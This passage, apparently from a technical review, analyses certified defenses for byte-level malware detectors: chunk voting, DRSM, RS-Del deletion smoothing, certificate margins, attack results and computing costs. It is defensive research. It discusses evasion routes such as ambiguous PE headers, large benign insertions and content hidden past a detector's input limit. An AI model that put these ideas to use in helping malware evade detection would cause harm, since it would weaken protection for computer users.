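The defender chooses a chunk size z, which was 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 bytes in the experiments. In each training pass, the network receives one chunk from a random position in each file, with the label of the whole file. To classify a new file, the detector cuts it into consecutive chunks and takes a majority vote. A tie counts as malware, as in DRSM.

The number of chunks therefore grows with file size. A 250,000-byte program fits in a single DRSM-8 chunk but has 489 chunks of 512 bytes here, so a small patch affects only a tiny share of the votes.

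The network receives only the chunk. Levine and Feizi blank out the rest of the image, which keeps the visible part in its original position. Gibert and colleagues remove the rest of the file, which shortens the input and hides where the chunk came from. Because the same network classifies every chunk, a chunk gets the same vote wherever it lies in the file. The insertion certificate depends on this property, which DRSM lacks if it trains a separate network for each position.

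### Padding the headers and sections

Before splitting the file, the detector adds zeros to the end of the headers and of each section until the length of each is a multiple of the chunk size. It pads only its own copy of the file, so the program does not change.

Suppose a chunk is four bytes long and a file has six header bytes (H), five bytes of code (C) and three bytes of data (D). An attacker inserts a new three-byte section (X) after the header.

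```
Original file
  without padding   HHHH | HHCC | CCCD | DD00
  with padding      HHHH | HH00 | CCCC | C000 | DDD0

After the insertion
  without padding   HHHH | HHXX | XCCC | CCDD | D000
  with padding      HHHH | HH00 | XXX0 | CCCC | C000 | DDD0
```

With padding, all five original chunks survive and the attacker only adds a sixth, whereas only the first chunk survives without it. Each section receives fewer zeros than one chunk holds, so the padding never creates an all-zero chunk, unlike the padding of short files in DRSM.

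The padding changes almost nothing at the smallest chunk size, 512 bytes. Microsoft sets the file alignment to 512 bytes by default and allows only powers of two from 512 to 65,536. These are all multiples of 512, so the sections of a file that follows the rules already line up with 512-byte chunks and need padding only when the chunks are larger.

### The margins for overwriting and inserting

As in DRSM, each changed chunk can reduce the malicious lead by two. A new chunk can reduce it by only one, because it adds a benign vote without removing a malicious one. If an attack changes m existing chunks and adds a new ones, a malicious verdict with n_m malicious and n_b benign votes is safe if

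n_m − n_b ≥ 2m + a.

A benign verdict again needs a strictly larger lead.

A patch of p bytes adds no chunks and changes at most Δ = ceil(p / z) + 1 of them, as in DRSM, so the required lead is 2Δ. An inserted block that occupies its own chunks changes no existing votes and adds ceil(p / z) new votes. Gibert and colleagues require a lead of Δ for insertions, one vote more than necessary in this case.

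For example, suppose a malware file has 100 chunks of 512 bytes, of which 80 vote "malicious" and 20 "benign", a lead of 60. For overwriting, Δ can be at most 30, which allows a patch of 29 × 512 = 14,848 bytes. For insertion, Δ can be 60, which allows 59 × 512 = 30,208 bytes. The detector can tolerate about twice as much inserted content because the original chunks still vote.

When an attack changes several blocks, the counts for each block add up. In the same file, 15 two-byte patches would therefore use up the whole budget for overwriting, although they change only 30 bytes in total.

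### Votes that the insertion theorem leaves out

The insertion theorem requires a lead that is slightly too small, for the same reason as with bytes appended to a partly filled chunk. When an attacker extends a section whose last chunk is partly padding, the new bytes fill that chunk first and can reverse its vote. The malicious count then falls by one while the benign count rises by as much as Δ, so the lead has to be Δ + 1.

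For example, suppose a small program has two chunks of 4,096 bytes, both voting "malicious", and its only section has 3,584 bytes of content. If the attacker adds 1,024 bytes to the end of the section, 512 of them fill the existing chunk and 512 start a new one. Δ and the lead are both 2, so the theorem certifies the file. But the vote can change from 2–0 to 1–2, and the detector would then classify the file as benign.

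The theorem also does not account for changes to the headers. In Microsoft's format, the section table records each section's size and position in the file. An attacker who enlarges, adds or moves a section normally has to edit that table, which changes at least one header chunk. Only appending bytes after the last section avoids this edit.

The flaw is easy to repair with the rule 2m + a. If the headers fill two chunks, both votes could flip, reducing the lead by four. For the file with 100 chunks and a lead of 60, the guarantee then covers 56 new chunks, or 28,672 bytes, instead of 30,208. The correction matters mainly for small files. A unanimous file of ten chunks would lose a third of its guarantee, which would fall from 4,608 bytes to 3,072.

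Padding causes a similar problem for patches. It puts sections that are adjacent on disk into separate chunks, so one patch can change more than Δ chunks. With 4,096-byte chunks, Δ is 2 for a 4,096-byte patch, but that patch could run across nine 512-byte sections and change nine chunks. A defender could treat the pieces in different sections as separate patches and add up their counts. Few attackers could overwrite several whole sections and still have a working program, but the theorem is stated for every patch of the given size.

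### The headers must be read the same way before and after

The detector finds the sections by reading the file's headers, which the attacker can edit. The proof holds only if the detector still finds the original sections in the same places after the attack. The new content must also go between sections, at the end of a section, in a new section or after the last section. The certificate doesn't cover bytes inserted in the middle of a section, because they shift the rest of that section.

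*Lost in the Loader* (Nisi, Graziano and colleagues, 2021) gives good reason to doubt that headers have one reliable interpretation. It models how Windows XP, 7 and 10 and several analysis and antivirus tools read PE files, and finds that even the three versions of Windows differ. An attacker can create a program that runs normally while an analysis tool extracts false information from it or rejects it as malformed. A search of new VirusTotal submissions found malware already exploiting some of these differences.

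If an edited header makes the detector place a section boundary elsewhere, the padding moves too, and every chunk of that section may change. The number of inserted bytes does not limit how many chunks change. This also weakens the patch certificate, because a patch of a few bytes in the section table could rearrange chunks throughout the file. Without padding, chunk boundaries depend only on positions in the file, so the patch certificate does not have this weakness.

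With 512-byte chunks, a defender could skip the padding and avoid most of this risk. As long as an altered program follows Microsoft's alignment rules, any insertion moves the later sections by a multiple of 512 bytes, so whole chunks move together and no parser is needed. But the attacker may not follow the rules, and Nisi and colleagues point out that the specification doesn't define how a loader should handle a file that breaks them. The defender would have to check the alignment, which would require some parsing.

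### Clean accuracy on BODMAS

Gibert and colleagues again used BODMAS programs of up to 1 MB, 39,360 benign and 37,742 malicious, and put the newest files in the test set.

The networks used were MalConv, MalConvGCT and AvastConv. MalConvGCT is a later version of MalConv with a second sub-network that summarizes the whole input and uses the summary to suppress irrelevant regions. AvastConv has four convolution layers with much narrower filters than MalConv, and it averages the final responses instead of keeping only the strongest.

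The comparison defenses are byte masking at a 20% rate and random deletion at a 3% rate, each with a vote over 20 copies. The table shows clean accuracy on the test set.

| Network | Alone | Masking | Deletion | 512-byte chunks | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 96.96% | 98.60% | 98.09% | 96.06% | 92.90% | 95.64% | 96.23% |
| MalConvGCT | 96.71% | 99.17% | 99.36% | 95.75% | 96.46% | 96.29% | 93.26% |
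| AvastConv | 98.69% | 98.36% | 98.65% | 96.24% | 96.05% | 95.85% | 95.10% |

With the best chunk size, voting lowers the performance of MalConv and MalConvGCT by less than one percentage point and that of AvastConv by about two and a half. These drops are surprisingly small, given that a 512-byte chunk holds only one of MalConv's standard windows and that the networks Raff and colleagues trained on small pieces did poorly on new files. Gibert and colleagues find that single chunks are harder to classify than whole files, but that voting recovers most of the loss.

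Some of the differences are probably noise. MalConv does worse with 1,024-byte chunks than with 512 or 2,048, for no obvious reason. AvastConv's chunk detectors classify about 87% of the validation files correctly but 95% to 96% of the test files, even though the test files are newer and should, if anything, be harder. A vendor could not rely on the higher figure without knowing why the two periods differ.

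The paper reports the area under the ROC curve but not false alarm rates. The area normally summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. Here it is within 0.2 points of the accuracy for every model, which suggests that Gibert and colleagues calculated it from the final verdicts alone. If so, it does not measure performance at the very low false alarm rates that vendors need.

### Certified accuracy by size of change

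Because the files vary so much in length, Gibert and colleagues measure each patch or inserted block as a percentage of the original file. The table pairs each patch size with an inserted block twice as large.

| Network and chunk size | 10% overwritten | 20% inserted | 20% overwritten | 40% inserted | 45% overwritten | 90% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, 512 | 93.49% | 93.68% | 88.21% | 88.49% | 40.26% | 43.06% |
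| MalConv, 4,096 | 89.77% | 92.18% | 83.52% | 87.10% | 25.34% | 32.04% |
| MalConvGCT, 512 | 92.86% | 93.09% | 88.63% | 89.08% | 37.69% | 39.45% |
| MalConvGCT, 4,096 | 90.66% | 93.24% | 85.16% | 88.63% | 22.55% | 28.89% |
| AvastConv, 512 | 94.06% | 94.23% | 88.62% | 88.97% | 39.38% | 41.96% |
| AvastConv, 4,096 | 88.73% | 91.33% | 80.88% | 84.66% | 20.99% | 26.94% |

The paired columns are close because an overwritten chunk can reduce the malicious margin by two votes, while an inserted chunk can reduce it by only one. A malicious file with N chunks needs a malicious vote share of about ½ + q + 1/N to stay detected after a patch that covers a share q of the file, and about ½ + q/2 + 1/(2N) after an insertion of the same size. Certified accuracy reaches zero when the attacker overwrites half the file or inserts as much content as the file already holds, because even a unanimous vote is then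 not enough.

The table also shows how consistently a file's chunks are classified. Certifying a file against a 20% patch requires slightly more than 70% of its chunks to receive the same label, and 88% of the test files meet this threshold with MalConv at 512 bytes. A 45% patch requires more than 95%, which 40% of files meet. Because a program's chunks may contain icons, text or tables as well as code, this agreement suggests that the network relies on traits spread through the whole file, much as RS-Del seems to on Sleipnir2.

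Smaller chunks generally certify more files, but MalConvGCT certifies 65.75% of files against a 40% patch with 1,024-byte chunks and only 57.58% with 512-byte chunks.

For MalConvGCT with 4,096-byte chunks, the reported certified accuracy against a 1% insertion is 95.10%, but the reported clean accuracy is 93.26%. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so one of these figures must be wrong.

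MalConv with 512-byte chunks certifies 85.57% of files against an insertion half as long as the file, but this figure includes benign files. As with DRSM, a certified benign file is still classified as benign after an attacker inserts malicious code within the certified size, so a vendor would want separate figures for benign and malicious files.

### Results against attacks

Gibert and colleagues ran five attacks on 500 malicious test files. Four of the attacks insert content, and the combined attack inserts it in several places. The table gives the share of altered files that each detector still flags as malicious, with certified accuracy in parentheses. The chunk sizes are 512 bytes for MalConv, 2,048 for MalConvGCT and 1,024 for AvastConv.

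| What the attack changes | MalConv alone | MalConv, chunks | MalConvGCT alone | MalConvGCT, chunks | AvastConv alone | AvastConv, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2% | 96.8% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 97.8% | 94.2% |
| Slack space and appended data, 10,000 bytes | 85.0% | 95.8% (95.4%) | 70.2% | 96.2% (94.4%) | 93.6% | 93.0% (92.8%) |
| Inserts 4,096 bytes after the headers | 35.6% | 96.6% (96.6%) | 76.8% | 96.6% (96.6%) | 31.2% | 94.2% (93.8%) |
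| Adds ten sections from benign programs (GAMMA) | 26.2% | 96.2% (93.4%) | 93.8% | 93.0% (84.4%) | 58.8% | 93.6% (90.6%) |
| Extends unused space inside the file | 22.2% | 96.0% (90.4%) | 62.6% | 95.4% (84.0%) | 20.6% | 93.0% (86.2%) |
| All of these combined | 33.0% | 85.2% (81.6%) | 81.0% | 83.0% (69.6%) | 31.2% | 79.2% (73.0%) |

With voting, MalConv recognizes 96% of the malware with extended unused space, compared with 22% without it. Voting helps MalConvGCT less consistently. It slightly lowers detection of GAMMA and raises detection of the combined attack by only two percentage points. Smaller chunks help against GAMMA. With 512-byte chunks, MalConvGCT recognizes 94.6% of those files and certifies 92%.

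The attacks were not very strong. Gibert and colleagues attacked a majority vote directly with a genetic algorithm, which tries many variants and keeps those with the best scores, but they ran it for at most 50 rounds of ten variants each. The combined attack should be at least as effective as any of its parts. But MalConv on its own detects 33% of the files after the combined attack and only 22% after the attack that extends unused space, so the search evidently missed better solutions.

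The certificates are useful here because they hold no matter how well the attack searches. MalConv with chunks detects 96.6% of files after the 4,096-byte insertion, and its certified accuracy is also 96.6%, so by the theorem a better search could not have evaded detection on more files. Since this attack edits the headers, the corrected margin might lower the certified accuracy somewhat. The paper does not explain how it combines the two margins when an attack both overwrites and inserts bytes.

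The comparison with deletion is unfair to RS-Del. Under the combined attack, MalConv with 3% deletion still detects 66% of the malware, compared with 25% for masking and 85.2% for chunk voting. Gibert and colleagues write that they took the 3% from the RS-Del paper, but in that paper's attack experiments, Huang and colleagues deleted 97% of the bytes and kept 3%. Gibert and colleagues may have confused the two figures. Deleting 3% provides no certificate even for a single edit, so these results don't show how RS-Del would have performed if used as intended.

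Under chunk voting, an attacker can give a malware file a benign majority by adding as much benign content as the file already contains, and a small margin cannot prevent this. Gibert and colleagues tested this and found that detection falls sharply once the added content matches the size of the original. Their GAMMA experiment had limited added content relative to file size. Without such a limit, an attacker can easily append a megabyte to a 250,000-byte program. Ponte and colleagues suggest that injected benign content may also explain why chunk voting did poorly in their 2026 tests.

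### Chunks at random positions or sized by percentage

*A Robust Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors* (Gibert, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024) instead makes each chunk a fixed percentage of the file, so a longer program has longer chunks rather than more of them. The journal version is *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert Llauradó, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024).

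The detector can take chunks from random positions or in order from the beginning of the file to the end. Chunks taken in order may overlap. If each chunk is 5% of the file, 20 chunks cover the file without overlapping, but with 100 chunks, each overlaps the next by 80%. The published pseudocode for the in-order version seems to contain an error, because with 20 chunks of 5% it starts every chunk within the first 20 bytes of the file.

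The experiments used MalConv and the BODMAS dataset. Both versions classified about 87% of the validation files correctly with chunks of 1% of the file, and about 96% with chunks of 5%. On the test set, accuracy was 97.3% with random chunks and 97.6% with ordered chunks, compared with 98.0% for MalConv alone. A training pass took 4.1 minutes instead of 22.1 because the network processed only one chunk of each file.

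Both versions also resisted attacks well. When an attack inserted 4,096 bytes after the headers, the random-chunk version still detected 97.0% of 500 malware files and the ordered-chunk version 96.8%, while MalConv alone detected 40.8%. After GAMMA added ten sections, the figures were 95.2%, 94.8% and 42.2%, respectively. The attacker could at most double the size of the file.

We can infer little about the network from the first result when the chunks are random. In a 250,000-byte program with 5% chunks, only about 2% of the possible chunks contain any of the 4,096 inserted bytes, so the attacker can hardly influence the vote whatever those bytes are. Random chunks also seldom include the headers, since only about 0.4% contain any of the program's first 1,024 bytes. This protects the detector from attacks on the headers, but the detector also rarely receives the part of the file MalConv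 normally relies on most.

Gibert and colleagues prove no certificate for either version, so the evidence for their robustness is only empirical. The random-chunk version could be certified against overwriting. In a file of n bytes, a chunk of k bytes can start at n − k + 1 positions, and at most k + p − 1 of these make it overlap a patch of p bytes. For a 100,000-byte file with 5,000-byte chunks and a 1,000-byte patch, that is 5,999 of 95,001 positions, or 6.3%. The patch could change at most that share of the votes, so a malicious verdict would be safe if its true vote share were at least 56.3%. The detector would have to estimate that share from samples, as RS-Del does.

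Insertions are harder to certify against because adding bytes lengthens the file and changes the size of every chunk, so the altered file may contain none of the original chunks. The section-aligned detector can certify robustness to insertions because its chunk sizes are fixed.

### Using the votes to locate suspicious regions

A chunk detector scores each part of the file and gives a verdict for the whole. With 512-byte chunks, a 250,000-byte program has 489 scores, which an analyst can plot as a map to decide where to look first. Gibert and colleagues present such maps for two malware families, AutoInject and GandCrab. The maps of files from the same family resemble each other and differ from those of the other family.

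These examples show that the scores are consistent, but not that they point to malicious code. Training labels every chunk of a malware file "malicious", even the harmless ones, so a high score means only that a chunk resembles content common in malicious training files. That content could be an icon or a standard library that one malware family happens to use. The paper does not compare the maps with an analyst's findings.

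Gibert and colleagues suggest in their paper on percentage-sized chunks that more precise labels might improve both the maps and the detector's accuracy. They also propose looking for ways to identify inserted content and remove it before the vote. This would address the attack that chunk voting handles worst, in which an attacker inserts a large block of benign content whose chunks outvote the malicious ones.

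## The computing cost of certifying a long executable

A chunk-voting detector counts votes to reach its verdict, and simple arithmetic on that count gives the certificate. RS-Del estimates its vote share from copies of the file with bytes deleted at random. A verdict with a certificate takes 5,000 copies, 1,000 to choose the label and 4,000 to bound its share, and MalConv must run once on each copy.

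The number of calls is only a rough measure of the work, because some calls are much longer than others. The table shows the arithmetic for a file of one million bytes.

| Detector | Calls to the network | Bytes per call | Total bytes the network reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv alone | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 million |
| DRSM-8 | 8 | 262,144 | 2.1 million, half of them padding |
| Section-aligned chunks of 512 bytes | About 1,950 | 512 | 1 million |
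| RS-Del, 99.5% deletion | 5,000 | About 5,000 | 25 million |
| RS-Del, 95% deletion | 5,000 | About 50,000 | 250 million |
| Byte masking at any rate | 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 billion |

Deleting more bytes raises the largest possible radius and also reduces the number of bytes the network must process. Masking more bytes doesn't reduce the computation, because a masked copy is as long as the original.

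### Time per file

Huang and colleagues report how long they took to certify each test set. The last column divides that time by the number of files.

| Test set | Detector | Share deleted or masked | Total time | Average per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2, 13,904 files | MalConv alone, no certificate | None | 5 minutes | 0.02 seconds |
| Sleipnir2 | RS-Del, single bytes | 95% | 65 hours | 17 seconds |
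| Sleipnir2 | RS-Del, whole instructions | 95% | 140 hours | 36 seconds |
| Sleipnir2 | Byte masking | 95% | 210 hours | 54 seconds |
| VTFeed, 27,832 files | MalConv alone, no certificate | None | 4 minutes | 0.01 seconds |
| VTFeed | RS-Del, single bytes | 97% | 500 hours | 65 seconds |

RS-Del took 780 times as long as plain MalConv on Sleipnir2 and 7,500 times as long on VTFeed. These ratios are not directly comparable because the hardware and deletion rates differ. Each Sleipnir2 job had one NVIDIA P100 graphics processor (GPU) and 12 ordinary processor (CPU) cores. The VTFeed server had a newer GPU, an RTX 3090, but used only six CPU cores. VTFeed's typical file is also about twice as long. If most of the running time is spent on the CPU, twice the length and half the cores would together explain roughly a fourfold difference.

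These times are for detectors with deletion rates of 95% and 97%, which cannot certify a radius above 13 and 22 bytes respectively. The detector with the best certificates has a deletion rate of 99.5%, and Huang and colleagues give no time for it. They say that their other settings ran faster, so it took less than 17 seconds per Sleipnir2 file.

### Where the time goes

Huang and colleagues also timed a vote over 1,000 copies of a single 1 MB file on a desktop computer with an RTX 3090. The CPU made the copies and the GPU ran MalConv on them.

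| Method | Making the copies | Running MalConv |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, 90% | 10.42 seconds | 0.070 seconds |
| Deletion, 99% | 8.79 seconds | 0.043 seconds |
| Masking, 90% | 15.29 seconds | 0.352 seconds |
| Masking, 99% | 15.60 seconds | 0.352 seconds |

At 99% deletion, the neural network, MalConv, accounts for less than half a percent of the time. A full certificate needs five times as many copies and takes about 44 seconds, of which MalConv uses 0.2. By these figures, masking takes only 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as deletion, although Huang and colleagues describe deletion as about 150% faster.

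Most of this computing time is avoidable. The code was unoptimized and ran as a single process, and Huang and colleagues point out that it could make the copies in parallel or on the GPU. Deletion also takes almost as long at 99% as at 90%, although only a tenth as many bytes survive, which suggests that the program does some work for every byte of the original. It could instead draw the length of each gap between surviving bytes. If it drew a gap of exactly g bytes with probability p_del^g × (1 − p_del), the copies would have the same distribution and the certificate would not change. For a 1 MB file at 99%, each copy would need about 10,000 random draws instead of a million.

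The time spent in the network is harder to reduce. Raising the deletion rate from 90% to 99% cuts the copies to a tenth of their length but lowers MalConv's time only from 0.070 to 0.043 seconds. These times fit a fixed time of about 0.04 milliseconds per copy plus 0.3 milliseconds for each megabyte in the copy. At 99.5% deletion, the fixed time would therefore make up nearly all of the network's time. Even if making the copies took no time, 5,000 calls to MalConv would take about 0.2 seconds, some 600 times as long as running it once on the whole file.

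### Running on an ordinary processor

Antivirus software often runs on computers without a powerful GPU. Gibert and colleagues measured the average time per file on an Intel Core i7 processor, using programs of up to 1 MB.

| Network | Alone | Masking, 20 copies | Deletion, 20 copies | Chunk voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 0.013 seconds | 0.288 seconds | 0.274 seconds | 0.054 seconds |
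| MalConvGCT | 0.058 seconds | 1.404 seconds | 1.327 seconds | 0.554 seconds |
| AvastConv | 0.054 seconds | 1.408 seconds | 1.275 seconds | 0.673 seconds |

Chunk voting reads each file once but takes 4 to 12 times as long as the network alone, probably because hundreds of short calls have more overhead than a single long call. With MalConv, chunk voting still takes only a twentieth of a second per file.

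With 100 copies instead of 20, MalConv with deletion takes 1.42 seconds, so the time grows in proportion to the number of copies. At that rate, 5,000 copies would take over a minute. But Gibert and colleagues deleted only 3% of the bytes, so each copy was almost as long as the original file. RS-Del at a 99.5% deletion rate would leave the network far less to process, and their timings don't show how long that would take.

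Gibert and colleagues consider randomized smoothing too slow for real-time detection. This is fair for a scanner that must check each program before it opens. In 2026, Ponte and colleagues reported CPU times that support this view, about 1.7 seconds per file for MalConv with deletion and 0.01 seconds for chunk voting. Speed matters less for a service that analyzes suspicious files overnight.

A slow detector is also hard to test. Huang and colleagues let each attack run for up to 200 rounds and repeated it five times per file. With one vote of 1,000 copies per round, that would take almost two and a half hours for a 1 MB file at the desktop's speed, so they used only 100 copies per vote in direct attacks. Ponte and colleagues did not attack the certifiable detectors directly, because of the computation required.

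### How many samples a certificate needs

A vendor could use fewer than the 4,000 votes used to bound the share. If all m sampled votes agree, the lower bound on the true share is α^(1/m), where α is the accepted chance of error. The table gives the resulting radius for a simple majority vote.

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on the share, 95% confidence | Radius at 99.5% deletion, 95% confidence | Radius at 99.5% deletion, 99.9% confidence | Radius at 99.9% deletion, 95% confidence |
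|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.05% | 126 bytes | 113 bytes | 635 bytes |
| 1,000 | 99.70% | 137 bytes | 135 bytes | 686 bytes |
| 4,000 | 99.93% | 137 bytes | 137 bytes | 691 bytes |

At 99.5% deletion and 95% confidence, the last 3,000 votes do not increase the radius of a file with a unanimous vote. A detector that used 100 copies to choose the label and 100 more to bound its share would make 4% of the calls and still certify a radius of 126 bytes for such a file. Since the typical Sleipnir2 file has a nearly unanimous vote, this would be a sensible way to reduce computation for most of that collection.

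Larger samples are more useful when the vote is divided. If 95% of the copies vote for the verdict, 100 votes certify 101 bytes and 4,000 certify 117. Halving the uncertainty in this case takes four times as many votes. Larger samples also help more when a small share of malicious votes is enough to flag a file. If that share is 1%, a malicious file with a unanimous vote has a certified radius of 644 bytes after 100 votes, 866 after 1,000 and 904 after 4,000.

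Raising the confidence level adds relatively little computation. For a unanimous vote, the number of samples needed to reach a given lower bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so moving from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes 2.3 times as many. A defender who wanted 95% confidence that all 13,904 Sleipnir2 certificates were valid at once could divide the 5% risk among the files, which would take about 16,700 samples per file instead of 4,000.

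Classifying a file takes few copies. In Gibert and colleagues' tests with 3% deletion, going from 20 copies to 100 raised MalConv's area under the ROC curve only from 98.17% to 98.28%. A vendor could therefore classify every file with a small vote and compute certificates only for selected files. Evasion would be about as hard, because a certificate measures the smoothed classifier's resistance but doesn't increase it. However, a small vote is more likely to miss the true majority when the margin is narrow.

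Brute force, the alternative to sampling, would be far slower. The desktop GPU ran MalConv on about 2,800 full-length copies of the 1 MB file per second. At that speed, the 10³⁰⁸ queries for a radius of 128 bytes would take around 10²⁹⁷ years. Even checking only the file's roughly 510 million neighbors at an edit distance of one would take about 50 hours. But brute force would give a certain answer, and it would work for a detector without smoothing.

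### Training times

Smoothing adds much less computation to training than to certification, because the network receives one altered copy of each file per pass through the training data, not thousands. Huang and colleagues report these training times, measured on the same GPUs as for certification.

| Dataset | Detector | Training time | Passes completed | Passes until the network stopped improving |
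|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | MalConv alone | 22 hours | 50 | 15 |
| Sleipnir2 | RS-Del, bytes, 95% | 39 hours | 100 | 50 |
| Sleipnir2 | RS-Del, instructions, 95% | 48 hours | 100 | 20 |
| Sleipnir2 | Byte masking, 95% | 40 hours | 100 | 90 |
| VTFeed | MalConv alone | 139 hours | 100 | 25 |
| VTFeed | RS-Del, bytes, 97% | 152 hours | 100 | 20 |

On Sleipnir2, each training pass took 23 minutes for RS-Del and 26 for plain MalConv. RS-Del took longer in total because it ran twice as many passes. Training each network only until it converged would have taken about 7 hours for plain MalConv, 20 for byte-level RS-Del and 36 for masking.

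On the desktop computer, a pass took 329 to 354 seconds with deletion and 1,692 to 1,788 seconds with masking. Deletion was about five times faster, though Huang and colleagues call the difference an order of magnitude. On the cluster, the two methods took almost the same time per pass. The cluster jobs had only four CPU cores for training, so preparing the copies may have been the bottleneck, which would hide any time that deletion saves in the network.

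### Files longer than 2 MB

The computation needed to certify a file stops growing at 2 MB for both RS-Del and DRSM, because neither reads any further. The limit comes from the original MalConv, which needed 128 GB of GPU memory to train on 256 files at a time. Later networks often read less. *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (Coull and Gardner, 2019) used one that cuts files off at 100 KB, and the byte-level networks in Ponte and colleagues' 2026 comparison have limits of about 100 KB, 500 KB and 2 MB.

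Many real programs are longer. Raff, Fleshman and colleagues (2020) found in *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* that 14.2% of the files in EMBER2018, a collection of 800,000 Windows programs, exceed 2 MB. The largest has 271 million bytes, and a detector with a 2 MB limit reads less than 1% of it. Gibert and colleagues kept only programs of up to 1 MB from the BODMAS collection, which left 51% of its benign files and 66% of its malware. If they excluded files only for size, 43% of the collection is larger than 1 MB.

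If a file is longer than the detector's input limit, the certificate covers any change to the bytes past that limit, because the detector never reads them. This is mathematically sound and harmless for a malicious verdict, but it is a serious gap for a benign one, because the unread part could contain an entire malicious program without changing the verdict or the certificate. Raff and colleagues describe this as a trivial way to defeat MalConv, and smoothing does not prevent it.

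If an attacker inserts ten bytes near the start of a long file, the last ten bytes that the detector used to read move past the limit, so its input gains ten bytes and loses ten. This uses up ten edits of the certificate rather than twenty, because the two inputs have equal length and share all but ten of the original's bytes in the same order. Huang and colleagues' Theorem 5 then gives a vote share of at least μ − 1 + p_del^10, as for ten substitutions. The same holds if the attacker deletes ten bytes, which brings ten previously unread bytes into the input. The general radius of 137 bytes is therefore valid for long files too.

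The radius of 1,297 bytes for an attacker who can only delete does not hold for a file that extends well past the detector's input limit. Each deletion from such a file also adds a byte that the detector had not read before, so the proof guarantees a radius of only 137 bytes.

### Reading the whole file

Raff and colleagues removed the limit in 2020 by changing how MalConv trains. At most 128 windows affect the result, but the older method stored every window's responses in memory in case training needed them. The newer method works in two stages.

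1. It scans the file in overlapping pieces without storing intermediate results, and notes where each filter responds most strongly.
2. It copies those windows into a short sequence and trains on that sequence in the usual way.

Memory use no longer depends on file length. It fell from 128 GB to 1.1 GB, and one pass through the EMBER2018 training data took 1 hour 10 minutes instead of 21 hours 29 minutes, even though the network read 1.4 times as much data.

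Reading whole files did not improve accuracy (91.14%, compared with 91.27% when the network read only the first 2 MB), but it prevents attackers from hiding content past that limit. The savings also made a larger network practical. Gibert and colleagues tested this network as MalConvGCT, and it reached 93.29%. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) presents a newer byte-level detector, MalwareFormer, built on the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has an accuracy of 98.35% and a false positive rate of 1.94%, nearly four times the 0.5% that Huang and colleagues allowed.

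RS-Del could process long files even with a network that has a limited input size, if it deleted bytes before truncating the file. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the largest file in EMBER2018 would shrink to about 1.4 MB, which fits within MalConv's 2 MB limit. At the same rate, a network limited to 100 KB could handle files of nearly 20 MB. The proof sets no maximum file length, so the certificate would cover the whole file.

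The computing time would depend almost entirely on how the program makes the copies. At the desktop's speed, making 5,000 copies of the 271 MB file would take more than three hours, while MalConv would classify them in about two seconds. The certified radius would be at most 137 bytes, because it does not grow with file size.

Detectors could also be less accurate on such files, even without an attack. A malicious program of 250,000 bytes makes up only 2.5% of a 10 MB file, so the rest of the file could dilute the evidence of malware, as GAMMA's added content does.

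## Deletion rates that depend on length, and certificates from a single pass

RS-Del's certified radius does not grow with file length. Raising the deletion probability increases the radius but gives the base classifier fewer bytes as input.

The formula that Huang and colleagues proved for RS-Del makes this trade-off exact. With a simple majority vote, the largest possible radius is about 0.69/(1 − p_del). A file of n bytes keeps about (1 − p_del) × n of them. Multiplying the two cancels the deletion probability:

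radius × bytes kept ≈ 0.69 × n.

To certify edits to a share s of the file, the defender can therefore keep only about 0.69/s bytes per sample, whatever the file's length. If s is 1%, that is about 69 bytes.

| | 100 KB file | 2 MB file |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100,000 bytes | 2,097,152 bytes |
| 1% of the file | 1,000 bytes | 20,972 bytes |
| Deletion probability needed | 99.93% | 99.9967% |
| Average distance between surviving bytes | 1,400 bytes | 30,000 bytes |
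| Bytes kept per sample | 69 | 69 |

MalConv would have to recognize malware in almost every randomly deleted copy from a seventh of one 500-byte window. Experiments on Sleipnir2 suggest this is too little, since accuracy had already fallen to 83.7% when a typical file kept about 250 bytes. Keeping 500 bytes, enough to fill one window, limits the radius to 0.14% of the file, or about 2,900 bytes for a 2 MB file.

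Lowering the threshold for malicious verdicts helps somewhat, but it weakens the certificates for benign ones. If 5% of the votes are enough to flag a file, the ceiling for malicious files rises to about 3/(1 − p_del), and certifying 1% of the file leaves the classifier 300 bytes to read instead of 69.

### Deletion smoothing for text

The evidence that deletion rates should vary with length comes from text classification. CERT-ED, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024, deletes whole words instead of bytes and uses RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, as the base classifier. They tried deletion rates of 80%, 90% and 95% on five English datasets and chose the best rate for each dataset.

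| Dataset | Average length | Best deletion rate | Words kept on average | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 words | 80% | 8 | 93.33% | 2 words |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 words | 90% | 23 | 88.26% | 2 words |
| SpamAssassin (email) | 228 words | 90% | 23 | 97.81% | 6 words |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 words | 90% | 27 | 98.28% | 6 words |
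| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 words | 95% | 19 | 92.07% | 8 words |

Tolerance for deletion was lowest for the shortest texts and highest for the longest. Other factors also matter, since IMDB and SpamAssassin texts are about equally long but have very different radii. Huang and colleagues point out that a single word, such as "not", can decide a review's sentiment.

CERT-ED beat word masking on four of the five datasets in both clean accuracy and the number of altered texts that the certificate covers. On the fifth, AG-News, masking was slightly more accurate. It also held up better against one word-insertion attack, with 77.3% of texts still classified correctly against 67.9% for CERT-ED, even though masking's certificate does not cover insertions. This comparison favored masking, because each attack had a ten-minute limit and CERT-ED is about three times as fast, so the attacker could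 make an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to the masking detector.

### Why a variable rate breaks the proof

AdaptDel (Huang and colleagues, November 2025) lets the deletion rate depend on the input. This creates a difficulty because an attacker's edits may change the rate as well as the text.

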